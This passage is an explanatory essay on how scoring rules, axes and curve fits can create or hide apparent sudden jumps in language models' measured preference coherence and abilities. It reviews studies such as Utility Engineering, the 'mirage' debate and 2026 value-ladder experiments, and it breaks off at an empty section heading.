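# How metrics, axes and curve fits create or hide sudden changes in the measured preference coherence of language models

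## What preference coherence scores measure and what has been claimed about their trend

Researchers often borrow a method from economics and psychology to test whether a language model has anything like stable values. They describe two outcomes, make the model pick one, and repeat this for thousands of pairs. *Preference coherence* is the degree to which the picks are consistent with a single ranking of the outcomes. In this method, a model "prefers" a horse to a kayak if it tends to pick the horse, whether or not it feels anything about horses.

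Much of the present debate goes back to *Utility Engineering*, a February 2025 preprint by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues. They reported that the preferences of current models are highly coherent and that this coherence "emerges with scale". They concluded that models acquire value systems as they grow, and that people ought to inspect those values and sometimes rewrite them. These conclusions depend on a trend in coherence scores, which take several steps to compute.

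### From a forced choice to a sentence about emergence

Here is the chain, with one pair of outcomes followed through it.

1. The researcher writes a *forced choice*, a prompt that makes the model pick one of two options. Option A is "You receive a kayak", option B is "You receive a horse", and the model may answer only "A" or "B".
2. The researcher repeats the prompt, swapping the order half the time, and counts. If the horse wins 14 times out of 20, its *win probability* over the kayak is 0.7. The swapping is there because many models have a *position bias*, a tendency to pick whatever comes first (or second) regardless of what it says.
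3. Often the researcher then turns the win probability into a label, "horse over kayak". The label would be the same at 11 out of 20 and at 20 out of 20.
4. A formula boils down the labels, or the win probabilities, to one number for the whole model. Any such number is a *coherence score*.
5. The researcher plots the score against a *capability measure*, usually the model's result on some benchmark. Either axis can be linear or logarithmic.
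6. A line, a curve or a correlation coefficient summarises the cloud of points, one point per model.
7. Somebody writes a sentence such as "coherence emerges with scale".

A *thresholded score* first converts a continuous quantity into pass or fail, or into one of two labels. A *graded score* keeps the size of each success or violation. *Decisiveness*, the average distance of the win probabilities from one half, is graded because a pair at 0.7 contributes 0.2 and a pair at 1.0 contributes 0.5. Accuracy at predicting which option wins is thresholded because probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same.

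### What coherence means

Decision theorists' exact definition of coherent preferences has two parts. We can illustrate them with three options: a horse, a kayak and a coffee mug.

Preferences are *complete* if, for every pair of options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if they are consistent across pairs, so that a chooser who prefers the horse to the kayak and the kayak to the mug also prefers the horse to the mug. When both conditions hold for a finite set of options, there is a *utility function*, which assigns each option a number so that the preferred option always has the higher one. The horse, kayak and mug could be assigned 3, 2 and 1, or 300, 7 and 1, since only the order matters.

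If the chooser now takes the mug over the horse but keeps the other two choices, the result is a *cycle*. No three numbers can represent it, because the mug would need a higher number than the horse, the horse a higher number than the kayak, and the kayak a higher number than the mug. With one strict label per pair, three options have eight possible patterns, and two of them are cycles. A chooser who labelled each pair by tossing a coin would therefore produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

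Completeness is hard to test with forced choices, since a model that must answer "A" or "B" always picks one. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a stand-in. A model that picks the same outcome in 19 of 20 prompts seems to have a preference, while one that splits 10 to 10 does not. Decisiveness is reasonable to measure, but it is not quite completeness as they define it, because a chooser who was indifferent between all outcomes would be perfectly complete and get the lowest possible decisiveness score. They also note that rising decisiveness alone leaves open whether the preferences are coherent or "merely random arrangements".

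### The design of *Utility Engineering*

The study uses 500 short texts, each describing a possible state of the world, such as "You receive a kayak", "You become a fry cook at McDonald's", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". The main text reports 18 open models, which anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones. An appendix lists 28 open models as the set for most experiments, so the exact number of points behind a given plot is a little uncertain. The listed open models range from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

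Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about them all. In the version of their paper presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues query 8,965 pairs per model, about 7% of the total, and ask each question ten times in each order. They start with random pairs, then use an algorithm to pick most of the rest. It favours pairs whose outcomes look close in value and pairs it has seldom tried, so the data used for fitting contain an unusually high share of close calls. For evaluation they use randomly drawn pairs that were not used in the fit.

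To these data they fit a *Thurstonian* model, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each outcome gets a bell curve in place of a single number, with a mean $\mu$ for how much the model values the outcome and a variance $\sigma^2$ for how much that value wobbles from one question to the next. The predicted win probability of $x$ over $y$ is

$$p_{xy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

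Here $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x^2$ are the mean and variance for outcome $x$, $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are those for outcome $y$, and $\Phi$ (the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the horse has mean 1.0, the kayak has mean 0.5, and each has variance 0.5, then the denominator is 1 and $\Phi(0.5)$ is about 0.69, close to the 14 wins out of 20 above. With 500 outcomes, there are 1,000 parameters to fit. *Utility fit* is the general term for how well such a scheme, with one number per option plus noise, predicts a model's choices.

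The formula assumes that the underlying preferences cannot cycle, because an option's win probability exceeds one half exactly when its mean is higher. Any cycle in the answers must then be noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) makes this point about "random utility models" in general, then tests a rule that holds when the noise has the same distribution for every option. If the horse usually beats the kayak and the kayak usually beats the mug, the horse's win rate against the mug should be at least as high as the higher of those two win rates. All the language models in that study broke the rule significantly often. This does not refute the Thurstonian fit of 2025, which gives every outcome its own variance and so can break the rule without any cycle in the means. The result is still a reason not to treat a good fit as proof that one ranking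 lies behind the choices.

When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "A" regardless of which option was listed first. In both orders, it chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when the prompt forbids saying so. Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, so apparent position bias enters the coherence scores as indifference. To support this interpretation, they show that across many models, fitting utilities after this averaging markedly improves predictions of unseen choices.

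The horizontal axis shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, and runs from about 50% to 90%. "Scale" in the paper's headline claims therefore means MMLU accuracy, not model size. Larger models usually score higher, but a small recent model can outscore a large older one, and developers of proprietary models mostly don't disclose model sizes.

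### The trend claims

Three of the paper's trends bear directly on coherence. Average confidence rises with MMLU accuracy. This is decisiveness plus one half, so a model that splits every pair 90 to 10 has an average confidence of 90%. The probability that three randomly drawn outcomes form a cycle falls, to below 1% for the largest models. Utility-fit accuracy rises, meaning that the fitted utilities more often predict the winner of an unseen pair. To calculate this accuracy, the researchers convert both the prediction and the observed win probability into a label before comparing them.

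The conference version also includes a *null model*, a simulated chooser built without coherent preferences to show what score such a chooser gets. This one answers "A" or "B" at random.

| Score | Random chooser | GPT-4o | Correlation with MMLU across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% | 0.873 |
| Probability of a cycle | about 33% | about 2.5% | −0.787 (with the logarithm) |
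| Utility-fit accuracy | 50.3% | 92.0% | 0.756 |

The wide gap between the two middle columns shows that GPT-4o's choices are far from random. However, a few of the numbers need closer examination.

The random chooser's confidence is 58.7% rather than 50% because the sample is small. In 20 fair tosses, the side that comes up more often gets about 11.8 on average, which is 59%. A model that always answered "A" would score exactly 50% after averaging over both orders of the options. So the score has no single baseline for models without preferences, and two such models can differ by almost nine points.

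The cycle figures in the table are converted from base-10 logarithms, −0.484 and −1.61. The first gives about a third of all triples, which is more than the quarter expected if each pair were labelled by a coin toss, so the calculation must involve something besides one strict label per pair, perhaps the handling of ties. The second gives 2.5% for GPT-4o, which seems inconsistent with the sentence about cycles below 1%, since GPT-4o has the highest MMLU score of the 21 models that Mazeika and colleagues include in another plot. Either that sentence refers to other large models, or the two figures come from different calculations.

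They also checked whether the fitted utilities survive changes that shouldn't matter: translation into six other languages, typos, rephrased questions, different option labels, and a long stretch of software code before the question. The utilities changed little. But the checks used only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are both among the more capable models in the range, so they don't show whether the utilities of the weakest models, which the trend also depends on, are as stable.

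The same paper also reports trends that go beyond coherence in the narrow sense. As MMLU accuracy rises, the value a model puts on a gamble comes closer to the average value of its possible outcomes, and models more often answer open questions by naming the option with their highest fitted utility. These plots also have MMLU accuracy on the horizontal axis and are computed from the fitted utilities, so anything that affects the fit can affect them too.

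### Two senses of "emergence"

In ordinary use a thing emerges when it comes into view, fast or slow. Writing on language models has a narrower sense as well. *Sudden emergence* means that a property stays near its floor over a range of models and then rises steeply. A steady rise with scale is something else, and the two support different expectations. If coherence rises steadily, measurements on today's models say a fair amount about the next ones. If it arrives in a jump, a string of incoherent models tells nobody much about the model after them. (Mazeika and colleagues also speak of "emergent" values in the sense of values that developers did not program in. That concerns where values come from and has no bearing on the shape of a curve.)

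The paper mostly claims that coherence increases gradually with scale. It reports that the accuracy of the utility fit "steadily increases with scale" and, on confidence, that larger models are "more decisive and consistent". It also says that the probability of a cycle "decreases sharply with model scale", but "sharply" describes steepness, and a steep decline can still be regular. None of the three claims names a level of capability at which coherence suddenly appears. The headline verb, "emerges", may suggest a sudden jump, but the reported results do not claim one.

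Mazeika and colleagues come closest to describing emergence in the stronger sense when they discuss the models' internal activity. They trained simple linear predictors, known as probes, to read an outcome's utility from that activity. They write that the probe's accuracy "remains near chance" for smaller models, and that with scale it approaches the accuracy of the utilities fitted to choices. Accuracy that stays near chance and then rises fits the pattern of sudden emergence. But the plot includes only three models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, which is too few to tell whether accuracy jumped or rose gradually.

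The plotted data on utility fit are evidence against a sudden jump from chance level, at least within this set of models. The plot's vertical axis starts at around 65%, while the random chooser scores 50.3%. Even the weakest models shown are well above chance, so the plot has no flat stretch at chance level before a sudden rise.

The published correlations establish the trend's direction fairly convincingly, but not its shape, so they can't distinguish between the two senses. If models were spread evenly along the MMLU axis, with every model in the lower half at one value and every model in the upper half at a higher one, the correlation with MMLU would be 0.87, almost the same as for average confidence. A straight line with some scatter around it can give the same correlation as this perfect jump.

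Studies from 2026 disagree on whether coherence rises with capability. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that cycles become rarer and preferences stronger as capability rises. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) found that coherence "does not appear to emerge" with capability. Its main score is *strict monotonicity*, the share of win-rate curves that never fall as an option gets steadily better.

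The studies may disagree partly because they use different models and questions. But they also count different things as coherence, and they use different labels, axes and summary statistics to turn those counts into trends. How much of a trend's apparent shape, whether steady, sudden or flat, comes from the models rather than the measurement?

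## How a cut-off turns gradual change into a jump, and which jumps survive a better metric

Machine-learning researchers argued over this question before anyone plotted coherence scores, but about abilities such as adding, translating or passing an exam. Ability scores are a good place to start because we know which answers are right, so it's fairly easy to see how the scoring rule affects the results.

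### Emergent abilities as defined in 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a plot of test scores against training compute, scores for such an ability stay at the level of random guessing and then rise suddenly. The definition also implies that nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the small models. It became widely used, and *Emergence* (2025), a review that also covers physics and biology, reports more than 5,500 citations of the paper.

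One of their examples is an arithmetic test with three-digit sums and two-digit multiplications. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Another is MMLU, the exam that Mazeika and colleagues later put on the horizontal axis of their coherence plots. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

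A third example shows why the shape of such a curve matters in practice. GPT-3 failed a test of word meanings even at its largest size, 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later passed the test at 540 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer, "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". For six of the tasks they also computed the *cross-entropy loss*, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The loss improved even among small models whose test scores were still near chance. But they considered the metric an incomplete explanation at best, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tasks, which have no partly right answers.

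### Ten tokens that must all be right

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a derivation. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or digits. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows:

$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad c>0,\ \alpha<0.$$

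The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct token, so that probability is $p = \exp(-(N/c)^{\alpha})$, which rises smoothly towards 1. Suppose an answer is $L$ tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the accuracy is $p^L$. With a graded score, such as the number of wrong tokens, the expected value is $L(1-p)$, which is linear in $p$. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false and that the power law is only an illustration.

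For ten tokens the two scores come out like this.

| Accuracy per token | All ten right | Expected number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The last step adds 4 points of accuracy per token and 30 points of exact-match accuracy. Lower on the scale, a model that goes from 0.50 to 0.60 per token has improved as much as one that goes from 0.80 to 0.90, but its exact-match score only rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, which looks flat on most plots.

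Since $p^L = \exp(-L(N/c)^{\alpha})$, we can absorb the factor $L$ into the constant $c$. On a logarithmic axis of model size, the ten-token curve therefore has the same shape as the one-token curve but sits further to the right. With $\alpha=-0.5$, for instance, exact matching on ten tokens takes a hundred times as many parameters as on one token to reach the same accuracy. So under this formula, exact matching shifts the steep part of the curve, without making it steeper, into the range of sizes that researchers happen to plot, where the one-token curve is already levelling off.

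### Thresholds, products and short tests

The score in the ten-token example is a product, because many small successes have to happen together. Ajayi and colleagues' coherence score, strict monotonicity, is similar because a single fall anywhere fails the whole curve. Two other mechanisms can also produce a jump.

One kind of cut-off is a *hard threshold*. The usual multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the grade from 0 to 1. But a real test averages over many questions, and the average jumps only if the questions cross the threshold at about the same time. Suppose the probabilities of the correct options form a bell curve across two-option questions, and its mean rises from 0.46 to 0.54. If the standard deviation is 0.02,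 the share of questions graded correct rises from 2% to 98%. With the same threshold and a standard deviation of 0.2, it rises only from 42% to 58%. The same arithmetic applies to turning win probabilities into labels.

The other is a *short test*. With 100 questions, the smallest score above zero is 1%. A model that gets each of ten tokens right half the time has a true exact-match accuracy of about 0.1%, so it has roughly a 91% chance of scoring zero. With 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right. The short test has too few questions to detect such low accuracy reliably, so a score of zero can be mistaken for a missing ability.

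Adding questions fixes a test that is too short, but it doesn't remove the effect of a threshold or a product. A graded score can remove that effect, provided it still measures what we care about. Critics of Schaeffer and colleagues discussed this condition at length.

### The experiments on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the derivation's predictions on GPT-3 models, which multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. With exact matching, performance jumped when the answer had four or five digits. The jump disappeared when the researchers rescored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to get the correct answer. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model beat chance under exact matching, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically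 with answer length, as the formula predicts.

The experiment rightly keeps the outputs fixed and changes only the score, but it covers just the four models OpenAI offered at the time, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The largest model has about 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and a curve through only four points can easily look smooth.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci raise two further objections in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey since revised to include work from 2026. The first is that a jump remains. Small but nonzero scores look smooth on a logarithmic vertical axis, but in the same data accuracy still goes from under 10% to nearly 100% between neighbouring model sizes. I think most readers would find this objection fair, and accuracy does jump. But the extra test questions rule out the claim that small models can't do the task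 at all, which makes the jump somewhat less surprising.

Their second objection is that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic skill. For example, 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. This is a good objection, but it matters less for explaining how a cut-off turns gradual change into a jump, because a researcher can use the smooth error rate to predict exact-match accuracy even if that rate is a poor measure of arithmetic skill.

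The second set of tests used BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. A numerical screen flagged at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics as showing possible emergence. Only 4 metrics appeared in a hand-annotated list of emergent abilities, and two of them, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for over 92% of the claimed abilities.

That 92% is a share of the claims, and if contributors scored most tasks with these two metrics, most claims would involve them whatever the cause. The proportion of tasks under each metric that show a jump would be more useful. A further check on LaMDA tests the mechanism more directly. On tasks where LaMDA jumped under the multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth.

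They also point out how many places there were to look for a jump. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, some combinations will probably show one by chance. (They put the total at about a million combinations. Their own figures multiply to 88,000, which is still plenty.)

Finally they made jumps on purpose, in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they scored the same networks by the share of test images whose error fell below a cut-off $c$:

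$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\lVert x_n-\hat{x}_n\rVert^2 < c\right].$$

Here $M$ is the number of test images, $x_n$ is an image, $\hat{x}_n$ is its rebuilt version, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For suitable values of the cut-off $c$, an "ability" to rebuild images appeared all at once. Other networks, trained to classify handwritten characters, improved steadily on single characters but seemed to jump when they had to get several right in a row. So using a cut-off, or requiring several correct answers in a row, is enough to make steady improvement look like a jump. Finding out whether either did so in a particular language task requires examining the errors on that task.

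People often remember the conclusion of "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" as stronger than it is. Schaeffer, its lead author, told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says that language models may well have emergent abilities and that *some* earlier claims look like artefacts. It also allows that loss itself may follow a power law with a break in it, in which case some jumps would be real and others would come from the metric.

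### What the emergence score rewards

The numerical screen for BIG-Bench deserves a look of its own, since anyone could apply the same formula to coherence scores. Let $y_1, y_2, \dots$ be the test scores of a model family, ordered from the smallest model to the largest. The *emergence score* is

$$E = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i)\,\bigl(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i\bigr)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i-y_{i-1})^2}}.$$

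The formula divides the total range of scores by the size of a typical step. The result is positive if the best score belongs to a larger model than the worst score does.

Berti and colleagues object with an example in which four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90%. The range is 85, and the steps between scores are 5, 10 and 70. The squared steps are 25, 100 and 4,900, so the median is 100 and its square root is 10. The emergence score is therefore $85/10 = 8.5$. According to the survey, Schaeffer and colleagues count only emergence scores above 100 as emergent, though the formula contains no cut-off. Berti and colleagues suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might reasonably qualify too.

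But 8.5 is also below 20, so their example would fail under their own proposal. The problem seems to be the score more than the cut-off. A steady rise across four models scores only 3, because the range is three equal steps, and 8.5 is fairly high by comparison. If the four models' results had been 5%, 5.1%, 5.2% and 90%, the score would be 850. The final jump would be only slightly larger than in their example, so the hundredfold increase comes almost entirely from the smaller changes between the first three models.

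The emergence score is unreliable with only three models. Berti and colleagues cite a well-known jump, GPT-3's results on three-digit addition, which rise from 1% at 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The steps are 7 and 72, the median of their squares is about 2,617, and the emergence score is 1.5. A steady rise through three models scores 2, the maximum for any rising series of three. The formula also ignores the gaps between model sizes, so the move from 13 to 175 billion parameters counts as one step, just like the move from 6 to 13 billion. A low emergence score for a short series is therefore weak evidence against a jump, which also makes the "at most 5 of 39" count somewhat less reliable.

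### A tipping point in training loss

The most direct reply to the mirage argument would be a jump that remains when a graded score replaces the thresholded one. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report something close to that in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted test performance against *pre-training loss* (the average loss on the training text) instead of model size.

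On eight of the twelve tests, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all followed the same curve. The four tests were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, the school maths problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Their shared threshold is striking, though they are only two kinds of test, each in two languages.

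For the two exams, Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. The tipping point remained under both. The Brier score improved somewhat before the loss reached 2.2, but they argue that this early improvement doesn't reflect learning to answer the questions. On a four-option exam with evenly spread answers, a model that always puts all its probability on option A is right a quarter of the time, scoring 0, and wrong the rest of the time, scoring 2, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. Since both models give the same response whatever the question is, a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 may show only that a model has learnt to spread its probability evenly, and real progress starts below 0.75.

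This could undermine the mirage paper's own use of the Brier score. If part of LaMDA's smooth improvement under that score came from learning to hedge, the smoothness would be weak evidence about how the ability changed. Du and colleagues similarly criticize studies that track the probability of the right answer's text without comparing it to the wrong answers, since both can become more probable together. Like edit distance, a graded score can be smooth because it measures something other than the ability. Using decisiveness as a substitute for coherence carries the same risk.

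I don't think a tipping point in a continuous metric can show by itself that the model changed abruptly. A continuous score can still be a steep function of something smoother. Suppose an exam question needs five pieces of knowledge, the model has each independently with probability $q$, and it guesses among four options if any is missing. It then answers correctly with probability $0.25 + 0.75q^5$.

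| $q$ | Probability of the correct option |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.252 |
| 0.5 | 0.273 |
| 0.7 | 0.376 |
| 0.9 | 0.693 |

The knowledge grows in equal steps, but the score stays near chance before rising quickly. The score is again a product, as in the ten-token example, but here the multiplication comes from the question instead of the scoring rule. Du and colleagues' data look compatible with this, since they describe performance as climbing gradually once the loss falls below the threshold. Their formula sets performance to zero when the loss is above the threshold and lets it follow any increasing curve as the loss falls further, so a slow start from zero fits as well as a jump.

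Still, this defence of the mirage account is a bit too easy, because one can always invent a hidden quantity that makes a given curve smooth, and then no jump could ever count as real. The smoother quantity ought to be one that somebody has measured. Schaeffer and colleagues measured errors per token for arithmetic, but neither side of this exchange has measured anything like $q$ for MMLU.

Du and colleagues suspect that the exams show a jump because they are harder, which fits the five-pieces story quite well. Another possibility is that the models were only learning to reply in multiple-choice format, which may have revealed knowledge they already had. Du and colleagues have some evidence against this, because performance on RACE, a reading test that uses a similar format with worked examples in the prompt, rose from the beginning.

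### One training run per model

These plots also usually show each model size only once. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models per size, identical except for the *random seed*, the number that fixes a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 models per size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

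At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models handling the longer sums well, others hardly at all, and few in between. A researcher who trains one model per size gets a result from one cluster or the other each time. In a companion task on counting, the runs with the sharpest jump and the straightest line used different seeds but the same data and settings.

As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the average score and the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose more gradually, except between two and three layers. On this account, each run has more or less learnt the skill or hasn't, but the chance of learning it changes smoothly with size, which gives some support to both sides of the debate.

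Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they replaced exact matching with a continuous error measure to check for a scoring artefact. The measure was the loss on the worst token of each answer, averaged over answers.

This check has the same difficulty as before, because a smooth transformation can split one cluster in two. If runs form a bell curve on the log-odds scale, centred on even odds with a standard deviation of 3, then converting them to probabilities puts 23% of the runs below 0.1, another 23% above 0.9, and only about 5% between 0.45 and 0.55. Loss is a better choice because it has no upper limit and compresses the values less than a probability does, but it can still bunch the successful runs near zero.

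I find their grammar experiment more persuasive because we can tell what its clusters mean. The models learnt to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two different rules. One follows the structure of the sentence, which is right for English, and the other is a simpler shortcut based on word order. On new sentences where the rules give different answers, a model scores 100% if it follows the structural rule and 0% if it follows the shortcut. The scores of three-layer models formed a single hump around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. It's hard to see how a metric would produce that pattern from models all doing roughly the same thing.

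The evidence on full language models is less direct. Training a large model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a small pretrained model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and ran the further training 80 times. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the new training data, the resulting models formed two clusters. One scored near 0% because its models failed to give a valid option, and the other scored 25% or more. The distribution of MMLU loss across models also had more than one peak ($p<0.001$), while the distribution of ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak. However, these were damaged models relearning an exam format, and producing a valid option is a nearly all-or-nothing skill.

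One change in these experiments was abrupt. The successful cluster first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the experiments varied width instead. Both sizes are well below those at which most runs succeeded. Smaller models apparently can't learn the skill in any run. The abruptness is partly built in, because the numbers of layers and heads are small and can only change in whole steps.

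### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Hardly anyone now defends either extreme. Berti and colleagues conclude that sharp transitions don't depend on thresholded metrics, citing the two studies above and a 2025 experiment by Gu and colleagues. Gu's group mixed invented biographies into web text and measured how many of the facts the models learned. They found abrupt transitions as the models grew and as the share of biographies rose, and both appeared in the loss on held-out data.

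That last finding is probably the hardest to reconcile with the mirage account. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that loss falls smoothly, then show how a metric can make the change look sudden. If the loss on a particular kind of text doesn't fall smoothly, their assumption fails for that text, and a metric applied afterwards can't be the cause of the sudden change. The arithmetic results still stand, because there the researchers could see that the underlying errors changed smoothly.

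Some objections to Schaeffer and colleagues are weaker than others. The survey also lists four tasks from the 2022 paper that jump even under scores that give partial credit, among them translation from French to English. But a score can give partial credit without moving in proportion to the errors. The usual translation score, BLEU, compares short word sequences in the output with a reference translation. It takes a geometric mean of the match rates for sequences of one to four words, so an output with no matching four-word sequence scores zero however good the rest is. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU drops sharply when the error per token rises slightly.

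Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that emergence requires a simpler description of what happens inside the network, one that predicts its behaviour without referring to individual weights. A performance curve can't provide that description, whether it is smooth or abrupt. The survey adopts their 2025 proposal as its standard, and by that standard most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested.

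Berti and colleagues also report a contrary result. In 2025 Sun and Wang analysed two public collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models, allowing for differences between architectures, and found no flat stretch followed by a sharp rise on any of twelve benchmarks. But a curve through many model families can be smooth even if every family jumps. If ten families each jump from 25% to 75% at a different size, their average rises in ten steps of 5 points, which with some noise would look like a steady rise. The coherence plots of Mazeika and colleagues similarly pool models, with one training run per point, so a steady trend across their models doesn't rule out a jump within any one family.

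## Coherence tests that require every comparison to come out right

Anyone who prefers a horse to a kayak should also prefer a better horse to the same kayak. Ajayi and colleagues based their 2026 study of language models on this principle. Their main score, strict monotonicity, is all-or-nothing, like the ten-token test. They also published two less strict scores for the same answers, so we can check how much the strictness matters.

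### How the value ladders work

The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and turned each into a *ladder* of seven versions, called tiers, ordered from least to most desirable. The original was tier 4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the other six. Tiers could differ in the quality of a thing but not its quantity, so a ladder could vary how good a generator was but not how many there were. This rule excluded sums of money, which would probably have been the easiest outcomes for the models.

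OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then audited 146 ladders, and 100 passed. For a ladder to pass, GPT-5.5 had to pick the better tier in at least 95% of 42 head-to-head questions and sort all seven shuffled tiers correctly. Another check, on whether each step changed only the intended quality, was lenient. GPT-5.5 cleared all six steps on only 9 of the 146 ladders, and Ajayi and colleagues let another 115 through this check as inconclusive. They acknowledge that models may be unable to tell some neighbouring tiers apart, which matters a good deal because a single bad step can fail a curve.

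The study then compared each tier with the same 30 statements, ten times in each order. With 100 ladders, this gives 3,000 curves per model, each made up of seven win rates. The study covers 16 configurations, each a model with step-by-step reasoning either on or off.

Write $p_t$ for the win rate of tier $t$ against one comparison statement. The three scores are as follows.

- *Strict monotonicity* is the share of curves with $p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7$. A fall of any size fails the curve.
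- *Isotonic $R^2$* is graded. For each curve, a program finds the closest curve $\hat p_t$ that never falls and the closest one that never rises, and keeps whichever fits better. The score is $1-\sum_t (p_t-\hat p_t)^2/\sum_t (p_t-\bar p)^2$, where $\bar p$ is the curve's average, and it equals 1 for a perfect fit. On seven random numbers it can't average more than about 0.53.
- The *share of significant trends* is the proportion of curves that rise significantly ($p<0.05$) according to the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which compares every answer at a lower tier with every answer at a higher one.

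The table also shows head-to-head accuracy, which is how often a model picks the better of two tiers from the same ladder.

| Configuration | Strict monotonicity | Isotonic $R^2$ | Significant trends | Head-to-head accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, reasoning | 80.1% | 0.955 | 58.0% | 98.2% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 0.957 | 79.1% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 74.3% | 0.962 | 70.0% | 99.2% |
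| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 0.893 | 81.5% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 58.6% | 0.914 | 66.3% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning | 58.2% | 0.928 | 76.8% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 0.932 | 82.3% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 0.880 | 77.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 0.853 | 86.1% | 95.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | 0.964 | 87.4% | – |
| Average of all 16 | 59.5% | 0.932 | 77.2% | 97.3% |

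Ajayi and colleagues read the averages as showing that models respond to the tiers in the right direction but lack the full ordering that coherence requires. They expect a coherent model to score nearly 100% on strict monotonicity.

The three trend scores rank the models' coherence differently. GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only to predict text, ranks last of the 16 models on strict monotonicity but second on both of the other scores. Opus 4.6 with reasoning ranks first on strict monotonicity and last on significant trends.

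Most of the base model's failures must come from curves that rise overall but dip somewhere on the way. Ajayi and colleagues suggest instead that the base model has a strong trend in the wrong direction, since isotonic $R^2$ scores a falling curve as highly as a rising one. But their significance test, which counts only rises, finds a significant rise in 87.4% of the base model's curves, so at most about an eighth of the curves could trend in the wrong direction.

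### Six steps that all have to hold

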